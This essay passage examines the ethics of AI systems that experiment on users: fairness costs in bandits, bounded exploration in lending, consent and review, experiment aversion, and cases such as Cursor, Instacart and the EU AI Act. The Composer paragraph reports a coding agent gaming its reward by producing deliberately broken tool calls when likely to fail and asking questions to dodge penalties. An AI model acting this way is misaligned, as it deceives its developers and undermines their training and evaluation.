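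Two papers from 2026 quantify the downside of strict protections. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) replaces the ordinary average of users' expected rewards with a power mean, which gives extra weight to users who do badly. If two users expect 0.9 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5, but their power mean with exponent −2 is about 0.14. With k options, T users and exponent −q, the unavoidable loss per user rises from order √(k/T) to order √(k^q/T). For ten options and a q of 2, a system needs about ten times as many users to reach the same loss.

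*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) instead requires that similar users get similar chances of each action. Its bound on regret has two parts. The part from ordinary learning grows as √T, and the part from the fairness requirement grows as T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when users have d features and d is at least 4. For a million users (T = 1,000,000) and four features, ignoring constants, the learning part is 1,000 and the fairness part is 10,000.

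Much of the large difference from the 1% in the warfarin study comes from how fairness is defined. Baek and Farias only change which group does the testing. The stricter rules protect every individual, but they slow learning, so more people get an inferior treatment in the meantime.

### The cost of not exploring

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows why stopping exploration can be worse than continuing it, even if exploration is unfair. A lender never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, so it may never get evidence that contradicts a mistake in its old data.

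In one simulation by Yang and colleagues, qualified applicants have an average score of 10 and unqualified ones an average of 7, but the lender's data put the averages at 11 and 8. If both kinds of applicant are equally common and equally spread out, the best cutoff is halfway between the averages, so the lender sets it at 9.5 when it should be 8.5. The lender then turns away everyone below 9.5, so every unqualified borrower in the new data has a score above that, and the estimate of 8 can only rise. Yang and colleagues prove that a lender who never explores ends up overestimating the averages, even if the original data underestimated them. Cutoffs end up too high, and minority groups with historically low scores get too few loans.

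Lending at random to people below the cutoff would fix the data, but some of those borrowers would be very likely to default. Yang and colleagues propose bounded exploration instead:

1. The lender accepts everyone above the cutoff.
2. It sets a lower bound and accepts applicants between the bound and the cutoff with a small probability, which it reduces over time.
3. It rejects everyone below the bound.
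4. It uses the new repayment records to correct its estimates, then recalculates the cutoff and the bound.

To make the correction possible, the lender places the bound so that, if its current estimate is right, half of the unqualified borrowers between the bound and the cutoff will score above a chosen reference point and half below. If more than half score above that point, the estimate was too low and the lender raises it. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the truth if the scores have a single-peaked distribution with one unknown parameter.

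They tested the method on three sets of records: 48,842 from the 1994 US census, 1,664,500 from a newer version of the same data, and 174,048 credit scores. The census task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For the older census data, they formed a biased starting estimate from 2.5% of the records, then added the rest one at a time. The estimates moved toward the true values, and both accuracy and equality of opportunity between white and nonwhite people improved. The tests replayed old records and involved no real loans.

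Exploring less deeply slowed the correction but spared the lender its worst risks. Offering small trial loans had the same effect. These loans cost less when they fail, but they are weaker evidence because someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one. A fairness rule could also slow the correction. If equality of opportunity lowers the cutoff for a disadvantaged group, more of its members get loans immediately, but the lender explores a narrower range and its estimates for that group take longer to improve.

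The method worked least well for the group with the least data. The older census records included only 1,080 nonwhite people with high incomes, and the estimate for them was still wrong when the records ran out. The estimate became correct only after Yang and colleagues added synthetic records. They also placed no fairness constraint on the exploration itself, so a lender using their method could still give a disproportionate share of its trial loans to one group.

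## Can consent and ethics review protect users when software runs the experiment?

In their abstract, Bird and colleagues refer to autonomous systems' "resistance to some common mitigations". Researchers who experiment on people commonly rely on four mitigations: informed consent, the right to opt out, review before the study and audit after it. All four developed around experiments with a fixed plan, and some work better than others without one.

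### Consent and opting out

A researcher running a fixed experiment can tell volunteers what the treatments are, what might go wrong and when the study ends, but the operator of a learning system can't tell users as much in advance.

Users could still agree to limits on the experiment. The owner of a fitness device might accept weekly step targets within 10% of a doctor's recommendation, with a random target one week in ten, for six months. This consent is real because the owner knows the worst the device can do. Consent gets weaker as the range of actions widens, and it means very little for a system that writes text or code, because nobody can list everything the system might do. Consent can also go out of date. If engineers change the reward from steps walked to minutes spent in the app, the device is no longer running the experiment the owner agreed to.

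Companies seldom ask users for such specific consent. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, object that online companies treat acceptance of their terms of service as consent to research, although the terms are complex and hard to read. One alternative is to let the people affected decide together. Matias and Mou (2018), in *CivilServant*, present software that online communities and their moderators use to test their own policies. This brings the decision closer to the people it affects, though a moderator's approval still doesn't amount to consent from each member.

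Someone who leaves a fixed trial goes back to the ordinary treatment. In a learning system, the ordinary treatment is usually the current best policy, which other people's exploration produced, so users who opt out are free riding on those who stay. They also increase the chance that those who stay will be experimented on. Suppose a service needs 100,000 exploratory visits out of a million. If everyone takes part, each visit has a 10% chance of being exploratory. If the users behind half the visits opt out, the chance rises to 20% for the rest. Those who stay may just be the users who never found the opt-out setting, and the system learns what suits them and applies it to everybody.

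A company could close the loophole by giving people who opt out a version that never learns from anyone. On MSN, that version would have served them poorly, because a fixed policy became outdated within two days.

Some workers no longer have a choice. Tim Weiss, in a *Nature* column reposted as Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans*, writes that gig workers could opt in or out of platforms' tests twenty years ago. Now platforms covertly change how they score people's work, which affects workers' ratings and how much work they get, and workers waive their rights when they create an account. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, doubts that the ethical framework Weiss wants would be enough on its own, and reports that nearly 40% of users care more about transparency in such experiments than about any other factor, including the purpose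 of the research. Companies can offer transparency even when they can't get meaningful consent.

### Review and audit

An ethics board reviews a protocol before anyone takes part and can refuse it. In the United States, the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, assigns this review to institutional review boards. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research*, argue that the rule fits data science badly. (Crawford is also one of Bird's co-authors.) The rule inherited its boundary between research and practice from the Belmont Report, and that boundary has caused trouble even in medicine. They say it has led to tight regulation of research on best practices but none of untested changes to practice, and they cite the difficulties of a study on preventing catheter infections in intensive care.

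They also criticize the rule for assuming that research intervenes directly in a person's life, which data analysis rarely does. The rule also assumes that public data is harmless, although someone can combine several innocuous data sets to reveal intimate details about a person. It covers harm to individuals but not to communities. Computer scientists have also tended to think that they work with systems, not people.

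The point about intervention doesn't apply to autonomous experimentation, because a service that changes a driver's route has intervened. The point about communities still applies, since a board that considered only drivers would miss the residents of the back road. Metcalf and Crawford criticize proposed revisions of the Common Rule for largely excluding data science, and they want researchers to earn the right to regulate themselves by building public trust.

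Company experiments mostly escape this system. Polonioli and colleagues note that A/B tests rarely get an ethics review, and they offer four principles from medical ethics to fill the gap:

- Autonomy: respect people's right to make their own choices.
- Fairness: treat individuals fairly and equally.
- Non-maleficence: do not harm individuals.
- Beneficence: do good to people and the environment.

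They intend these as duties beyond what the law requires, and add a list of questions for the people who run the tests. The principles apply as easily to bandits as to A/B tests, but the procedure is harder to use with bandits. Their worked example is an ordinary A/B test of a social network's ranking algorithm. Like the team in the example, a team running a bandit can settle the business goal and the metric in advance, but it has no fixed ratio between the groups and may have no end point at which to review the results.

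Their idea of "ethical guardrails", limits used alongside the usual business metrics, is more promising because software can check them before every decision. A navigation service could limit each driver to two test trips a month, and a board could approve that rule without knowing which roads the service will test.

A review board would still need to monitor an experiment after approving it. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who favors outside review, points out in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), written with Chabris, that boards have the power to check whether researchers keep to the approved protocol but virtually never use it, partly because they lack resources. That may be tolerable for a study that lasts a week, but when a system replaces its policy every five minutes, a board's approval in January is weak evidence of what the system will be doing in June.

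Auditing works better for a system that changes constantly. With a log like the Decision Service's, an auditor can compare how often the system experimented on different groups without reading any of the 288 models that such a system goes through in a day. But the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and a company may have avoided collecting that information to protect privacy.

An audit still comes too late to prevent a loss. In fixed studies, researchers partly make up for this by debriefing participants, which means telling them afterward what happened. A learning system could use its log to do the same, for example by telling a user that Tuesday's route was a test and probably took eight minutes longer than the usual one would have. The technical obstacles are small, but managers' reluctance may be a bigger one. Meyer and Chabris describe managers who resisted debriefing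 their employees for fear of outrage.

### Is it safer not to experiment?

All these safeguards make experiments harder to run, and a company that stops experimenting still has to make decisions that affect its users. Matias, Ko and Mou (2016) titled an essay *The Obligation To Experiment*, and Meyer (2015) argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* that testing is sometimes morally obligatory.

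Meyer considers a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues of their age were saving. She could send everyone that letter on a hunch, or send everyone the old one. Meyer asks why, if both choices are acceptable, it should be an outrage to send each letter to half the staff and find out which one helps. Asking for consent first would spoil the result, because employees who knew about the comparison would behave differently.

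Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for this pattern of judgment in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, each participant read about one decision by a hospital director who wants to reduce catheter infections. The director either had safety precautions printed on doctors' badges, had them put on posters, or assigned patients at random to one or the other. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Badges averaged 3.93, posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. In the four experiments whose written comments the team analyzed, 18% of those who judged an experiment complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy did so, although neither kind of description mentioned consent. Healthcare providers reacted much as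 laypeople did.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer the simpler explanation that people may object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies in it. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a dessert picked at random from the two, even if none of them dislikes experiments. This fits the retirement scenario well, where 19.4% of people objected to each policy and 36.8% to the experiment, slightly less than the sum. The same holds in five of the other six scenarios that Dietvorst and his co-authors re-analyzed, and in the sixth, objections to the experiment exceed the sum by only 0.3 points.

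In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. They found that 37% rated the experiment below both policies, and 24% called it inappropriate while objecting to neither policy, but another 37% ranked it best. Nina Mazar and two colleagues later ran seven studies with new wording and participants from more countries. They found an aversion to experiments only in the study that copied the original exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that Mazar's team changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which ones mattered, and that some of its measures did show the aversion. A sizable minority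 therefore seems likely to object to a test of two policies they would accept, at least under some descriptions, though people in general may not.

Meyer's argument is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban experiments without consent. Bird and colleagues didn't propose such a ban, and two of them had put the possible duty to experiment on their workshop's agenda. The argument also covers only low-risk tests that measure how a practice affects the people subject to it, with subjects drawn at random from the population that stands to benefit. It excludes tests on passers-by and tests meant to extract money from users, and it allows a company to skip consent only when asking would ruin the data.

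A news site's bandit could meet those conditions, since most of its readers come back. The navigation service would have more difficulty meeting them, because some of its testers are one-time visitors and it may not choose them at random. In one version of the catheter scenario, the experiment ends after a year and the director gives every patient the better treatment, whereas a system that never stops exploring keeps giving some users the option that looks worse.

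### Cursor: learning from rejected code

Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), explain how the company trains the model on live users. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

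0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The training method requires the model to act partly at random, and it works only on data from the current version. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects responses and is ready for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each version handles roughly 25 to 33 million. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and gained mainly by having fewer bad ones to ignore.

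Here people chose the reward, and a learning system chose what each programmer saw. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may use code, prompts and editor actions to train its models if a user turns off Privacy Mode. With the mode on, which is the default for Enterprise teams, Cursor promises never to train on the user's code. But that promise doesn't cover which suggestions the user sees. A programmer could keep every line out of training and still receive suggestions from a version released that afternoon and improved using other people's rejections. A bad suggestion wastes only a second or two, so it would be hard to object to this very strongly.

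More is at stake with Composer, Cursor's coding agent, because it edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a new version every five hours, but each must first pass automated tests for serious regressions. These tests are a form of advance review that keeps pace with the system, though they check the quality of the product rather than the ethics of the experiment.

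Monitoring afterward also proved necessary. Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The engineers noticed and changed the reward. Earlier, they had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and the model had learned to produce a broken call whenever it was likely to fail the task. Jackson and his co-authors argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than on a benchmark, because real users are less forgiving, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. They are probably right, but this approach relies on customers to find the bugs.

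### Instacart: five prices for a dozen eggs

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, bought the AI pricing firm Eversight in 2022. In *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, working with Consumer Reports and the media group More Perfect Union, exposed price experiments on Instacart's platform. In five sessions in September 2025, 437 volunteers put the same products from the same store into their carts at the same time and took screenshots, as Gardner and Gedye (2026) describe in *Same Cart Different Price*. Almost three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. Some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did, and they did not know they were in an experiment, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games*.

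Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart replied that it offered the prices at random and did not base them on personal data or demand. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., the same dozen eggs had five prices, including $3.99 and $4.69. If Instacart's account is right, who paid more was a matter of chance. It is less clear whether people or Eversight's software picked the five prices. It is also impossible to tell from the screenshots whether the software moved shoppers toward the more profitable prices as sales came in, because an A/B test and a bandit can look identical at a single moment. An investigator would have to repeat the exercise for weeks or obtain the log.

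Shoppers gave no meaningful consent, and they could hardly opt out of something they didn't know about. Meyer's defense of experiments is also weak here if the aim was to learn how much people would pay. The law professor Ryan Calo had raised this objection to Meyer and Chabris in 2015, warning that firms sometimes experiment "to extract rent".

An audit by outsiders ended the price tests. In December 2025, Instacart stopped letting retailers run them, a decision that Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits to the investigation. Instacart also ended retailers' access to the Eversight technology used for the tests, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*. Audits suit prices because two shoppers can compare them, but two drivers on different roads would find it much harder to discover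 that one of them was part of a test.

### The EU's rules on real-world testing

European law is stricter about consent, but only for a short list of systems. Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, apply to companies that test certain high-risk AI systems on people before putting them on the market. Participants must give informed consent after learning the test's purpose, duration and conditions, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company needs a national authority's approval for its testing plan and can normally test for up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test.

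The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these articles, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems. High-risk systems include software that scores borrowers or allocates work according to workers' behavior, so a prototype that experimented on gig workers could need their consent. Ordinary code completion and grocery pricing are not on the high-risk list. The two articles also apply only until a product's launch, so a high-risk system that keeps exploring afterward must meet other requirements of the Act, but not the consent rule for test subjects.
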